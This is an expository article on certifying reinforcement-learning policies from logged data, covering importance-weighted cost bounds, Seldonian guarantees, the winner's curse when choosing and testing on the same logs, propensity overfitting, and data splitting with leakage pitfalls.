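# Choosing and certifying a policy from the same logs: data splitting, candidate selection and multiple comparisons

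## What a cost certificate for a policy claims

A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each available action, given what a system can observe. Insulin dosing programs follow policies, as does the software that decides which advertisement a website visitor sees. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that searches for good policies, usually finds them by trial and error. That is a poor method where a bad policy could hurt somebody or lose a lot of money, so people try to judge a new policy before running it, using records of an old one. This is called off-policy evaluation. A cost certificate turns the judgment into a yes-or-no decision with a limit on how often the decision is wrong.

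An *episode* is one complete run, such as a day of insulin dosing. The *logs* are the episodes in which an earlier policy, the *behavior policy*, chose the actions. A *candidate* is a policy that somebody proposes to certify. Every episode has a *cost*, a number that grows with whatever the user wants to avoid, and a policy's *expected cost* is its long-run average cost per episode. The user sets a *cost limit*, the largest expected cost that a certified policy may have, and an *error level* δ, the largest acceptable probability that the procedure returns a policy over that limit.

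The procedure computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost and returns the candidate if the bound is at or below the limit. The usual proof that this works assumes the candidate was fixed before anyone looked at the logs. If the candidate came from a search through the same logs, the error rate can be far above δ.

### Weighted costs

The behavior policy did not take each action as often as the candidate would, so the plain average of the logged costs describes the wrong policy. Importance sampling corrects for this by reweighting episodes. Write π for the candidate, b for the behavior policy, and aₜ and sₜ for the action and the situation at step t. The importance weight of an episode is a product with one ratio for each step:

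w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

The *weighted cost* is w times the episode's cost C. For example, suppose an episode has two decisions. The candidate would take the first logged action with probability 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the behavior policy, and both policies would take the second with probability 0.5. The weight is then 2, so a cost of 0.4 becomes a weighted cost of 0.8.

For a policy settled in advance, the weighted cost is an unbiased estimate of the expected cost. The probability of a whole episode τ is the product of the action probabilities and of the environment's own probabilities (how it starts, how it responds). The environment's part is the same under both policies and cancels, which leaves w = Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | b). Then, summing over all possible episodes:

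E[w·C] = Σ Pr(τ | b) · [Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | b)] · C(τ)

= Σ Pr(τ | π) · C(τ) = the expected cost of π

Both lines hold only if π is the same in every term of the sum, a condition that fails when π depends on which episodes were logged.

The behavior policy must also give positive probability to every action that the candidate might take, which is called the support condition. Otherwise some of the candidate's possible episodes can never appear in the logs, and the estimate is too low on average. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that its lower bound on reward remains valid without this condition, because underestimating reward only makes the bound more cautious. This argument doesn't carry over to a cost certificate, because underestimating cost makes the candidate look safer than it is.

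An unbiased estimate can still take extreme values, because multiplying twenty ratios can give an enormous number. Thomas and colleagues found this in a simplified version of the mountain car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Over 100,000 episodes, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but their upper bound on the possible values was over a billion. Most of the difficulty in bounding an expected cost comes from this long right tail.

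### Three ways to get a bound

Most papers in this literature give lower bounds because they are about reward, where the danger is a value that is too low. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) note in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* that a cost is a negative reward, so flipping the sign turns a lower bound on reward into an upper bound on cost. The upper bound doesn't need a new estimator either, since *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) describes getting lower and upper bounds from the same unbiased estimates.

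A concentration inequality is the cautious choice. The best known is Hoeffding's. If n independent weighted costs all lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

expected cost ≤ average weighted cost + R · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Hoeffding's bound holds at any sample size and for any distribution within the range R, but its margin grows in proportion to R. On the mountain car data, it gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 on a return that cannot fall below zero. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the sample variance and divides the range by n instead of √n, gave −129,703. Thomas and colleagues got a usable bound of 0.154 by capping each weighted return at a threshold, which they set on a separate twentieth of the data.

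Capping works there because it can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the original mean. Capping weighted costs directly would be wrong, because an upper bound on the capped mean could be below the true expected cost. If costs lie between 0 and 1, we can instead bound the mean of w·(1 − C) from below. Under the support condition, that mean equals one minus the expected cost, so a lower bound of 0.6 on it gives an upper bound of 0.4 on the expected cost. Without the condition, the mean is smaller, so the upper bound on cost is still valid but more conservative.

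Student's t gives a much tighter bound. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, an online tutorial, gives it as the average plus q·s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation and q is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This bound does not depend on the range, but it assumes that the average is normally distributed. The central limit theorem makes that roughly true for large n, though how large n must be depends on the tail of the distribution.

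The bootstrap replaces the normal curve with a distribution estimated from the data. It draws n weighted costs from the logs with replacement, averages them, repeats this some 2,000 times, and reads the bound off the sorted averages. The version commonly used here, BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), adjusts where in the sorted averages the bound is read to allow for bias and skew. The bootstrap relies on the logs resembling the population they came from, including its tail, and they don't if they happen to miss the rare, huge weights. Its advantage is that it uses data efficiently. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) cites earlier work showing that bootstrap bounds can improve on concentration inequalities by an order of magnitude.

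Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tested all three bounds on a gamma distribution (shape 2, scale 50), which has a known mean and a heavy right tail somewhat like that of weighted returns. They drew between 20 and 2,000 values, computed a 95% lower bound on the mean, and ran 100,000 trials. The concentration inequality, in its capped form, never failed. The t bound's failure rate was below the allowed 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's failure rate stayed near 5% at every sample size.

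That reassuring result for the t bound comes from a test of lower bounds only, and a long right tail affects upper bounds differently. A sample that misses the tail has both a low average and a low standard deviation. This is harmless for a lower bound, but an upper bound then adds a small margin to a low estimate. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives a first-order formula for the effect. For this gamma distribution, with 200 values and a nominal failure rate of 5%, the formula gives failure rates of about 3.9% for the lower t bound and 6.1% for the upper one. With 20 values, the rates are roughly 1.5% and 8.5%.

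Hesterberg's simulations used an exponential population and two-sided 95% intervals. The ordinary t interval needed about 5,000 observations before its error on each side came within 10% of the nominal rate. The bootstrap t, which estimates the distribution of the t statistic by resampling, needed 101. He did not include BCa, so his simulations don't show whether its good record on lower bounds extends to the upper bounds that a cost certificate uses. A user who wants the t bound and has costs between 0 and 1 can bound w·(1 − C) from below instead, which puts the long tail on the side opposite the bound, where it is harmless.

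### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is a statement about an algorithm:

Pr(the algorithm returns a policy whose expected cost is over the limit) ≤ δ

The randomness comes from the logs and any random numbers the algorithm uses. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, explain that the probability cannot apply to a given policy, because the policy either meets the limit or doesn't, and the probability that it does is therefore 0 or 1. The event that the same procedure, run on fresh logs, would return a policy that violates the limit has a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

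Certification at δ = 0.05 means that the procedure passes a policy that violates the limit at most 5% of the time, not that a certified policy has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. If somebody always submits the same bad policy, every certificate issued is wrong, even though the 5% bound holds. Some work in this area makes a different claim, about the policy given the data. Satija and colleagues, for instance, set up their problem in Bayesian terms, with a probability conditional on the logs.

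The guarantee also assumes that the environment will behave as it did when the logs were collected. Thomas and colleagues warn that if the environment drifts, the stated probability is only approximate, whichever bound the user picked.

An algorithm can only meet such a guarantee if it is allowed to return no new policy. The standard output in that case is *No Solution Found* (NSF), and the existing policy stays in place. Because NSF never counts as an error, an algorithm that always returns it meets the guarantee but is useless. The *pass rate*, the share of runs in which a procedure returns a new policy, therefore matters as much as the error rate. This approach may not fit when there is no acceptable existing policy to fall back on and someone must still make a decision.

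The general form of the guarantee has a name from science fiction. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call an algorithm Seldonian, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon, if it satisfies

Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every constraint i

Here D is the data, a(D) is what the algorithm returns, and gᵢ is a measure of undesirable behavior that is positive when the behavior is unacceptable. For a cost certificate, g is the expected cost minus the cost limit, and g(NSF) is at most 0 by definition. The 2017 preprint prints this last inequality reversed. An algorithm that relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that an average is exactly normally distributed, is only quasi-Seldonian. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses "semi-safe" for much the same thing.

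Each constraint has its own δᵢ, and each guarantee covers only its own constraint. With two constraints at δᵢ = 0.05, the probability of returning a policy that breaks at least one of them can reach 0.10. A user who wants both to hold together with probability at least 0.95 has to combine them into a single constraint or split the 0.05 between them.

The limit can be the existing policy's own cost. In the paper's diabetes example, a policy sets insulin doses before meals, the cost measures the amount of low blood sugar in a day, and the constraint forbids any increase over the existing policy. In 200 trials with simulated patients, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that broke the constraint, and it could improve on the existing policy with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm that only penalized low blood sugar in its objective often proposed policies that made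 it more common. The paper presents the result as a proof of principle.

### A worked example

Suppose the logs hold 5,000 episodes, the weighted costs have standard deviation 1, the cost limit is 0.50, and δ is 0.05. Suppose also that the average is close enough to normal to use the normal quantile, 1.645. The standard error is 1/√5,000 = 0.0141, and the margin is 1.645 × 0.0141 = 0.0233. A policy chosen in advance passes if its average weighted cost is at most 0.50 − 0.0233 = 0.4767.

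A policy whose true expected cost is exactly 0.50 then passes 5% of the time. Even in this easiest case, a policy at 0.4767 is within the limit but passes only half the time, and a policy needs a true cost of about 0.453 to pass 95% of the time.

How much worse it gets without the normal approximation depends on the largest weighted cost that the user cannot rule out. With the same 5,000 episodes and the same standard deviation, the margins are:

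| Bound | Largest possible weighted cost 10 | Largest possible weighted cost 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.173 | 1.731 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.056 | 0.211 |
| Normal approximation | 0.023 | 0.023 |

In the right-hand column, Hoeffding's inequality could not certify a policy even if every logged cost were zero. If the weighted costs had a skewness of 10, the 5% bound in the bottom row would, by Hesterberg's formula, have a true error rate of about 6.6%, even before the logs were used to search for a policy.

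## Why a certificate fails on the data that chose the policy

Suppose somebody searches the logs for a good policy and then certifies the winner on the same logs. The usual proof, applied to that winner, runs as follows:

1. The candidate's weighted costs are independent, and each is an unbiased estimate of its expected cost.
2. Given independent, unbiased estimates, the upper bound falls below the expected cost with probability at most δ.
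3. A candidate that breaks the limit can pass only if its upper bound falls below its expected cost.
4. So the procedure returns a policy that breaks the limit with probability at most δ.

The premise that the weighted costs are unbiased is false here, because it holds only for a policy fixed in advance, and a search makes the policy depend on the logs. A concentration inequality proves the claim about the bound. The claim about passing is arithmetic, since a bound of at most 0.50 is below any cost above 0.50.

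One logged episode is enough to show the failure. Let the behavior policy toss a fair coin between actions A and B, both of which always cost 1, and let the candidates be "always A" and "always B". If the log shows A, the weighted cost of "always A" is 2 and that of "always B" is 0. If the log shows B, the numbers swap. Each candidate's estimate averages 1 over the two possible logs, which is correct. But the candidate with the lower estimate has an estimate of 0 whichever action the log shows, and its true cost is 1. The sum that should equal the expected cost has become

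Pr(A | always B) · 1 + Pr(B | always A) · 1 = 0

The two probabilities belong to different policies, so they need not add up to 1. The weighted episodes are also not independent, because one episode can change which policy is selected, and therefore the weights of all the other episodes.

A certificate computed on the data that chose the policy is subject to the winner's curse, in which the option that looks best usually looks better than it is. As *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains, optimizing and evaluating on the same data selects for favorable random errors, so the winner's estimate is biased even if the errors average zero. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, therefore claim unbiasedness for each fixed candidate but not for the selected one.

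### How fast the error rate grows

Thomas and colleagues introduce the problem in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* with a search over two policies. The user tests both on all the data and returns one that passes. Each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability at most δ, but the procedure errs if either test errs, so its error rate can be as large as 2δ.

The error rate reaches 2δ only if both policies break the limit and the two tests are never wrong on the same logs. With δ = 0.05 and independent errors, the rate is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If only one of the two policies breaks the limit, the rate is at most 0.05, because passing the other policy is not an error.

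In the earlier example, with 5,000 episodes and a cost limit of 0.50, the standard error is 0.0141 and a policy passes if its average weighted cost is at most 0.4767. Suppose a search compares K candidates whose estimates are independent and roughly normal, and returns the one with the lowest estimate if it passes. If all the candidates are bad and each passes with probability p, the search returns a bad policy with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

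| Candidates | Error rate, true costs at the limit | Error rate, true costs 0.52 | Average lowest estimate, true costs at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.492 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.011 | 0.478 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.11 | 0.465 |
| 1,000 | over 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.454 |

(Strictly, a policy at exactly 0.50 keeps the limit, so "at the limit" means a hair above it.)

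With 100 candidates at the limit, the lowest estimate is on average about 2.5 standard errors below the true value, but the certificate's margin is only 1.645 standard errors, so a wrong certificate is almost certain. A candidate at 0.52 passes with a probability of only about 0.0011, but a search over 1,000 such candidates still produces a wrong certificate two times in three.

More data helps with the candidates at 0.52 but not with those at the limit. With 20,000 episodes, the standard error halves and the 0.67 in the table drops to about 0.004. The 0.994 does not change, because the margin shrinks at the same rate as the random errors. So if the weights are well behaved and the search is over a fixed list, a large data set mostly confines wrong certificates to policies slightly over the limit. That may be tolerable in some applications, but it falls short of the certificate's stated guarantee.

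K is the number of policies the search compared, including those it discarded. A user who tries 1,000 settings and submits one has made 1,000 comparisons. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) call this hypothesis fishing in *CSPI-MT*. They warn that computing ordinary bounds on all the data and then picking a policy whose bound passes the threshold raises the error rate far above the stated level.

Assuming independent estimates is pessimistic. Candidates from one search often resemble each other and are evaluated on the same episodes, so chance variation that inflates one estimate often inflates many others. If all 100 candidates are copies of one policy, the error rate is still 0.05 because, as Bourigault and Bourigault note, duplicates add no selection problem. If the 100 estimates are instead jointly normal and every pair has correlation 0.5, the error rate for candidates at the limit falls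 from 0.994 to about 0.56. At correlation 0.9 it is about 0.19, still nearly four times the nominal 0.05.

The correlation can also be negative. Two policies that never take the same action can't both have a positive weight on the same single-decision episode. With the means and standard deviations used here, their weighted costs have a correlation of −0.25, which raises the two-policy error rate from 0.0975 to about 0.099. How much a real search inflates the error therefore depends on which policies it evaluates, and users rarely know the correlations. In one simulation by Bourigault and Bourigault, a rule that didn't account for the search falsely certified about 10% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%.

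### What importance weights add to the problem

The arithmetic so far would apply to any noisy estimate. Importance weighting makes the problem worse because the weights depend on the policy, so the search can change them. The search can lower the estimated cost by finding better actions, but it can also lower it by moving probability away from the actions taken in high-cost logged episodes. This shrinks those episodes' weights without making the policy any safer.

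Suppose the logs hold 5,000 visits to a clinic, each by a different patient, and the behavior policy chose among ten treatments uniformly at random. The loss for a visit is 1 if the treatment fails and 0 if it works. Every treatment has a 60% chance of failing for every patient, so every policy has an expected loss of 0.60 and none should be certified as meeting a limit of 0.50.

A flexible search can set the policy patient by patient. For each of the roughly 3,000 patients whose treatment failed, it picks a different treatment from the logged one, so the weight of that visit is 0/0.1 = 0. The other 2,000 visits have a cost of 0, so they add nothing whatever their weights. Every weighted cost is therefore 0, and so are the average, the standard deviation and the Student's t bound. Even Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any fixed policy here because no weight exceeds 10, gives an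 upper bound of only 0.173, so a policy with a true cost of 0.60 passes. A more cautious inequality of this kind doesn't repair the certificate, because the error is in applying a bound for a fixed policy to one chosen on the same data.

Bounding w·(1 − C) from below doesn't help either, although it works well for a long right tail. The search then does the opposite and follows the logged treatment for every patient who did well. Each of those 2,000 visits contributes 10, so the average over all 5,000 is 4 and the implied expected cost is 1 − 4 = −3.

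Swaminathan and Joachims named this *propensity overfitting* in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015). The propensity is the probability that the behavior policy gave to the logged action. Their example has k possible inputs and k possible outputs, with a loss of −2 for the matching output and −1 for any other. The best policy has an expected loss of −2, but if the logged inputs are all different, a policy that copies every logged output has an estimated loss of −k or lower. Adding 2 to every loss, which makes the losses 0 and 1, doesn't solve the problem, because many policies that avoid every logged output then have an estimated loss of 0, the same as the best policy. In ordinary supervised learning, where every prediction can be scored, adding a constant to the loss would not change which model has the lowest loss.

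One diagnostic is the mean weight, which has an expected value of 1 for any fixed policy under the support condition. A mean weight near 0 suggests that the search has dodged the logs, and one far above 1 suggests that it has copied them. Swaminathan and Joachims build the diagnostic into their estimator, which divides by the total weight instead of by the number of episodes:

self-normalized cost = Σ wᵢCᵢ / Σ wᵢ

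The result is a weighted average of the logged costs, so it stays within their range, and adding a constant to every cost shifts it by the same amount. It is biased, even for a fixed policy. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes it as a standard tool in off-policy evaluation, with lower variance than plain importance sampling and a bias that vanishes as the data grow.

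To test it, Swaminathan and Joachims took four data sets in which each item can carry several labels. They trained a behavior policy on 5% of each data set, let it label the training items, and gave the learning algorithms only the number of labels it got wrong. One algorithm searched with the conventional estimator and the other with the self-normalized one, and both penalized variance. The researchers also shifted the losses to be all positive or all negative. On the two larger data sets, averaged over ten runs, the learned policies came out like this:

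| Estimator and sign of the losses | Mean weight, TMC | Wrong labels per test item, TMC | Mean weight, LYRL | Wrong labels per test item, LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, positive | 0.000 | 17.305 | 0.175 | 2.399 |
| Conventional, negative | 2.802 | 2.152 | 1.230 | 0.914 |
| Self-normalized, positive | 0.941 | 2.079 | 0.945 | 0.799 |
| Self-normalized, negative | 0.938 | 2.072 | 0.945 | 0.799 |

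With positive losses, the case that matches a cost certificate, the conventional search on TMC ended with a mean weight of 0.000 and an average of 17 wrong labels out of 22. That is about five times as many as the policy that produced the logs (3.442), and more than the 11 expected from random guessing. The variance penalty didn't prevent this because avoiding the logged actions shrinks the estimated variance along with the estimated loss.

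These results are good evidence that self-normalization leads a search to better policies. They are much weaker evidence about certificates, because the experiments measured the quality of the learned policies and not the error rate of a bound. In the clinic example, the search could still reach a self-normalized cost of 0 by giving the logged treatment probability 0.25 for each of the 2,000 patients who did well and probability 0 for the rest. Those 2,000 weights are then 2.5, and the mean weight over all patients is exactly 1. The estimator also needed the variance penalty to do well on TMC. Without it, the result worsened from 2.072 to 3.609 wrong labels, slightly worse than the behavior policy.

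When an episode has several decisions, a policy has more opportunities to avoid the logged actions. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) points out that some patients arrive sicker than others, and a policy can choose their treatment but not how many of them arrive. A search on weighted returns can still raise its estimate by avoiding the logged actions for the sickest patients, because their episodes then drop out of the estimate. In the paper's one-step example, the best possible average reward is 0, but the policy the search selects has an estimated reward of 1.

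Liu and colleagues also ran several learning methods on a simulator of tumor growth, with values scaled so that random treatment scores 0 and the best known policy scores 100. For a method that used self-normalized, truncated weights and a variance penalty, the estimate on a validation set exceeded the true value by 15.7 on average. The standard error over five runs was 14.3, so this result alone is weak evidence of overestimation. A second version of the simulator gave stronger evidence, with an excess of 30.8 and a standard error of 12.6. However, one of the largest overestimates (80.5, in the first version) came from a method that doesn't maximize weighted returns in training, so propensity overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Self-normalized, truncated estimates can be biased even without any search. Liu and colleagues propose restricting the policy to actions that the logs contain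 for similar situations. In the first version of the simulator, the estimate for the restricted policy was within about 1.3 points of the true value.

This failure can occur without enormous weights, and no weight in the clinic example exceeds 10. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) also distinguishes this failure from the effect of large weights. If a policy class is flexible enough to fit every logged episode separately, the best-scoring policy in it doesn't depend on the size of the weights. In the paper's experiments, overfitting occurred even under uniform behavior policies, which help keep variance low.

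### Unbiased estimates that favor the worse policy

A search can also go wrong with only two candidates, neither fitted to the logs. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) calls a selection method unfair if it picks a worse policy more often than the best one, and shows that importance sampling can be unfair even though it is unbiased. Unbiased estimates are correct on average over many sets of logs, but the user picks the policy with the higher estimate on just one set.

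Their main example is a chain of ten states. Moving left earns 1 and returns to the start, and moving right earns nothing until the last state, where each further move right earns 10. The behavior policy moves left or right with equal probability for 200 steps. One candidate moves left 99% of the time and the other moves right 99% of the time, so their importance weights have the same distribution. Moving right is clearly better in the long run, yet with 1,000 episodes the importance sampling estimate was higher for the policy that usually moves left about 60% of the time. With the self-normalized estimator this happened about 95% of the time, so self-normalization, the remedy for propensity overfitting, made this problem worse. The large rewards need a long run of moves to the right, which the behavior policy rarely makes, so most sets of logs contain too little evidence of them.

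Episode length can mislead in a similar way. In another example, episodes last either 2 or 80 steps, and one candidate earns well in the short ones while the other earns well in the long ones. Running the policies gave median returns of 1.39 for the short-episode candidate and 39.52 for the long-episode one. Importance sampling ranked them in the wrong order, with median estimates of 0.98 and 0.010, because the product of ratios that makes up a weight is usually tiny over 80 steps.

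Doroudi and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for selection by importance sampling to be fair, meaning that the better policy is chosen at least half the time. Even this weak guarantee requires about 347,000 episodes if weights are at most 10, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two policies differ by 0.02. The condition is not necessary, and it rests on Hoeffding's inequality, so the true requirement may be far lower.

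Their examples are about rewards, where an estimate that is usually too low makes a good policy look bad. When the estimate is of a cost, the same skew can make a bad policy look good. Suppose a candidate always gives a treatment with a cost of 0.9, which the behavior policy gives once in 10,000 visits. In 61% of all sets of 5,000 visits, the treatment never appears and the candidate's estimated cost is 0. In the other 39%, the estimate is at least 10,000 × 0.9 / 5,000 = 1.8. The estimate averages 0.9 over all sets, which is the true cost, but a search for the lowest estimated cost will usually select this candidate over one with a true cost of 0.40.

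### Biased estimates, invalid bounds and poor choices

Selection can bias the estimate of the chosen policy's value, invalidate the bound on that value, or result in a poor policy. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

A certificate can be valid even if the estimate is biased. With 100 independent candidates at the limit, the lowest estimate averages 0.465 however wide the margin is, but the certificate is still valid if the margin is wide enough to cover all 100 candidates at once. The user shouldn't quote 0.465 as the policy's expected cost, though.

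A bound can also be invalid without any search. If somebody submits the candidate with the rare treatment before seeing the logs, its weighted costs are unbiased, but in 61% of cases they are all zero. The t bound is then zero too, and a policy with a cost of 0.9 passes. The bound fails because the average is not roughly normal, and keeping the search away from the test data would not correct that.

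A certificate can be wrong even when the search chose as well as possible. If all 1,000 candidates have a true cost of 0.52, no search can choose badly among them, yet the same-data certificate is wrong 67% of the time. A certificate can also be correct for a poor choice. In the ten-state chain, the shortsighted policy could pass a test on fresh data if the user set a low enough minimum return, and the user would then have a correct certificate for the worse of the two policies.

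## Splitting the data: one set to choose, one to test

The simplest way to keep a candidate independent of the episodes that test it is to leave those episodes out of the search. Thomas and colleagues used this idea in the batch algorithm of *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, and researchers still compare new methods with that algorithm. For example, *SNPL* (2025) adapts it as a baseline for policies that must meet several limits at once.

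Restated for costs, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the logs into selection data and test data. The 2015 paper puts one fifth of the episodes in the selection data and the rest in the test data.
2. Search the selection data for a single candidate.
3. Compute the candidate's upper cost bound at error level δ, using only the test data.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below the cost limit. Otherwise return NSF.

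Any batch reinforcement learning method can search for the candidate policy. Thomas and colleagues look for the policy with the highest estimated return among those they predict will pass the safety test. They use CMA-ES, an optimizer that repeatedly samples policies and moves toward the ones that score well, so the search can compare many policies. These comparisons don't require a correction to δ, because only one policy reaches the safety test.

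The search may use the number of test episodes, which it needs to predict how wide the margin will be. That number contains no information about the costs in the test data. But if the candidate fails, the user can't simply try the runner-up on the same test data, because that would be a second test with its own chance of error.

### Why the error rate stays at or below δ

Write S for the selection data, π_S for the candidate that the search finds in them, J(π) for a policy's expected cost, U for the upper bound from the test data and L for the cost limit. The proof treats S as already known:

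1. Once S is known, the search is over and π_S is one definite policy. (If the search uses random numbers, treat those as known too.)
2. The test episodes are independent of S, so knowing S does not change their distribution. Their weighted costs are independent and average J(π_S), because the policy is now the same in every term of the sum over possible episodes.
3. The ordinary bound for a fixed policy therefore applies: Pr(U < J(π_S) | S) ≤ δ.
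4. If π_S is over the limit, it can pass only if U ≤ L < J(π_S), which has probability at most δ. If π_S is within the limit, returning it is not an error.
5. This holds for every possible S, so it also holds on average:

Pr(the algorithm returns a policy over the limit) ≤ δ · Pr(π_S is over the limit) ≤ δ

The guarantee does not depend on the size or quality of the search. According to the UMass tutorial, it holds however the algorithm computes the candidate, provided that the algorithm does not use the test data.

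In the clinic example, every policy had a true cost of 0.60, and a search through all 5,000 visits found one with an estimated cost of 0. Suppose the search uses only 1,000 of the visits. It can still find a policy that avoids every treatment that failed among those 1,000 patients, for an estimated cost of 0. But the other 4,000 visits, which form the test set, are from different patients. If the policy treats these patients at random, as the behavior policy did, every test weight is 1, the average cost is about 0.60 and the upper bound is about 0.61. The limit is 0.50, so the output is NSF.

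A poor search lowers the pass rate, but it cannot push the error rate above δ as long as the bound is valid. *Example*, an online tutorial from the Seldonian Toolkit, describes a search for insulin settings in which a policy is a box of allowed values for two dosing parameters. When the developers let the search choose the box's size, it overfit by shrinking the box until it held only a few logged episodes. Penalizing small boxes did not fully solve the problem, so they fixed the area.

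The bound must be valid for whichever policy the search returns, which is harder to guarantee with Student's t and the bootstrap because they rely on large samples. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) proves that a test on held-out data keeps its error level in large samples, whatever rule picked the candidate. The proof requires conditions that hold uniformly over all the algorithms the rule could pick, because the choice can change as the sample grows.

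Without such conditions, a split may not help. The earlier candidate always gives a treatment with a cost of 0.9, which the behavior policy gives once in 10,000 visits. Suppose the search returns this candidate whenever its estimated cost is 0. The treatment is absent from the 1,000 selection visits in 90% of runs and from the 4,000 test visits in 67%. It is absent from both sets in 61% of runs, and in those runs the t bound is 0 and the candidate passes, which is as often as it passes without a split.

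Experiments often report error rates far below δ because of the factor Pr(π_S is over the limit) in the last line of the proof. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, used the split to train language models to be helpful while limiting the average harmfulness of their responses. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, every candidate passed and none was over the limit. The search evidently produced good candidates, so the trials are little evidence of whether the safety test would have stopped a bad one. Zero errors in 30 trials is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 9.5%.

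### The Mountain Car experiment

Thomas and colleagues tried the batch algorithm on the mountain car problem with 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 episodes. They ran 100 trials for each size with each of their three lower bounds on the return, which was scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They set δ to 0.05 and required the candidate to at least match the initial policy's estimated performance.

With 50 episodes, the concentration inequality never led to a new policy. With 200, the t bound and the BCa bootstrap gave an average return of about 0.6. The concentration inequality first gave improvements at 900 episodes, which the one-fifth rule divides into 180 for the search and 720 for the test. With 5,000 episodes, the algorithm reached an optimal policy with all three bounds. The bootstrap needed the least data and the concentration inequality the most. The paper also mentions, but doesn't plot, that adding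 cross-validation to the search reduced the number of episodes the concentration inequality needed for improvement from 900 to 400.

This is encouraging, since 900 episodes is not many for the most cautious of the three bounds. But the requirement was lenient, because a good mountain car policy is so much better than the initial one that even a wide margin can fit between them. The plotted averages also count an NSF as the initial policy's return, so they combine how often the algorithm returned a policy with how good that policy was. The results for the t bound and the bootstrap may not hold for upper bounds on cost.

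### How information leaks across the split

The proof requires test episodes that are independent of everything that influenced the candidate and the bound. This independence is easy to break, and a leak usually makes the results look better, so people have little reason to look for one.

Splitting the logs by step can put the start of a hospital stay in the selection data and the end in the test data. Both parts come from the same patient and course of illness, so the test data are not independent of the data used to choose the policy. The split also leaves incomplete episodes in the test data, and an episode's weight and total cost can't be computed from only part of it.

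**The same person in both sets.** Keeping episodes whole is not enough if the same people come back. Suppose 2,500 patients each visit the clinic twice and have the same randomly chosen treatment and the same result both times. One visit goes into the selection data and the other into the test data. The search finds a policy that never gives a patient the treatment that failed for them in the selection data. The same treatments failed for the same patients in the test data, so every weighted cost in the test is 0. Even Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound of only 0.245, and the policy passes although it will fail 60% of new patients. Real repeat visits are less alike, but they still make the policy look better than it is. Duplicate records cause the same error, for instance when somebody resamples the logs with replacement before splitting them.

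Repeat visits also cause trouble when all of a person's records are on the same side of the split. Suppose the test data hold 4,000 episodes from 400 people, and each person's ten episodes have identical weighted costs. The data then contain only 400 independent values, so the true standard error is about 3.2 times the one computed by treating episodes as independent, and a policy at the limit passes about 30% of the time instead of 5%. The solution is to split by person and to count people, not episodes, when computing the margin.

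A policy meant for one person is an exception. The Seldonian Toolkit's example tunes insulin settings for a single simulated patient, with one day as an episode, so it is right that all the data come from that patient. The days then need to be independent of one another. The simulator starts each day afresh, but a real patient's blood sugar carries over from one day to the next.

The code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, another page of the online tutorial, splits the data without shuffling them. If the records are sorted by person, this is safer than shuffling individual records, because at most one person's records end up in both sets. If they are sorted by time and the environment changes, the search uses older episodes and the test uses newer ones.

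The formula for the weighted cost and its bound, including any cap on large values, must be fixed before anyone applies it to the test data. Each cap gives a valid bound by itself, but someone who tries ten caps and reports the most favorable bound may have an error rate of up to 10δ. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by setting their cap on a separate twentieth of the data. With 720 test episodes, that means 36 for the cap and 684 for the bound. The 36 come from the test data, but this is not a leak because the bound does not use them.

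Learned models used in an estimate should also be fitted on separate data. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) certifies policies for a robot or program that has to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. Its estimator combines importance weights with predictions from a model of the environment and the teammates, which reduces the variance. The researchers fit the model on one part of the data and compute the estimates on the other, because using the same data for both could bias the estimates. They set the caps by hand, which is safe if done before seeing the test results.

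Chittepu and colleagues compute the cost with a learned model that scores how harmful a response is. If that model had been trained on the test prompts, its scores there might differ systematically from its scores on new prompts. Keeping the test prompts out of its training data prevents this, but the certificate still covers only the model's average score, so it will understate any kind of harm that the model scores too low.

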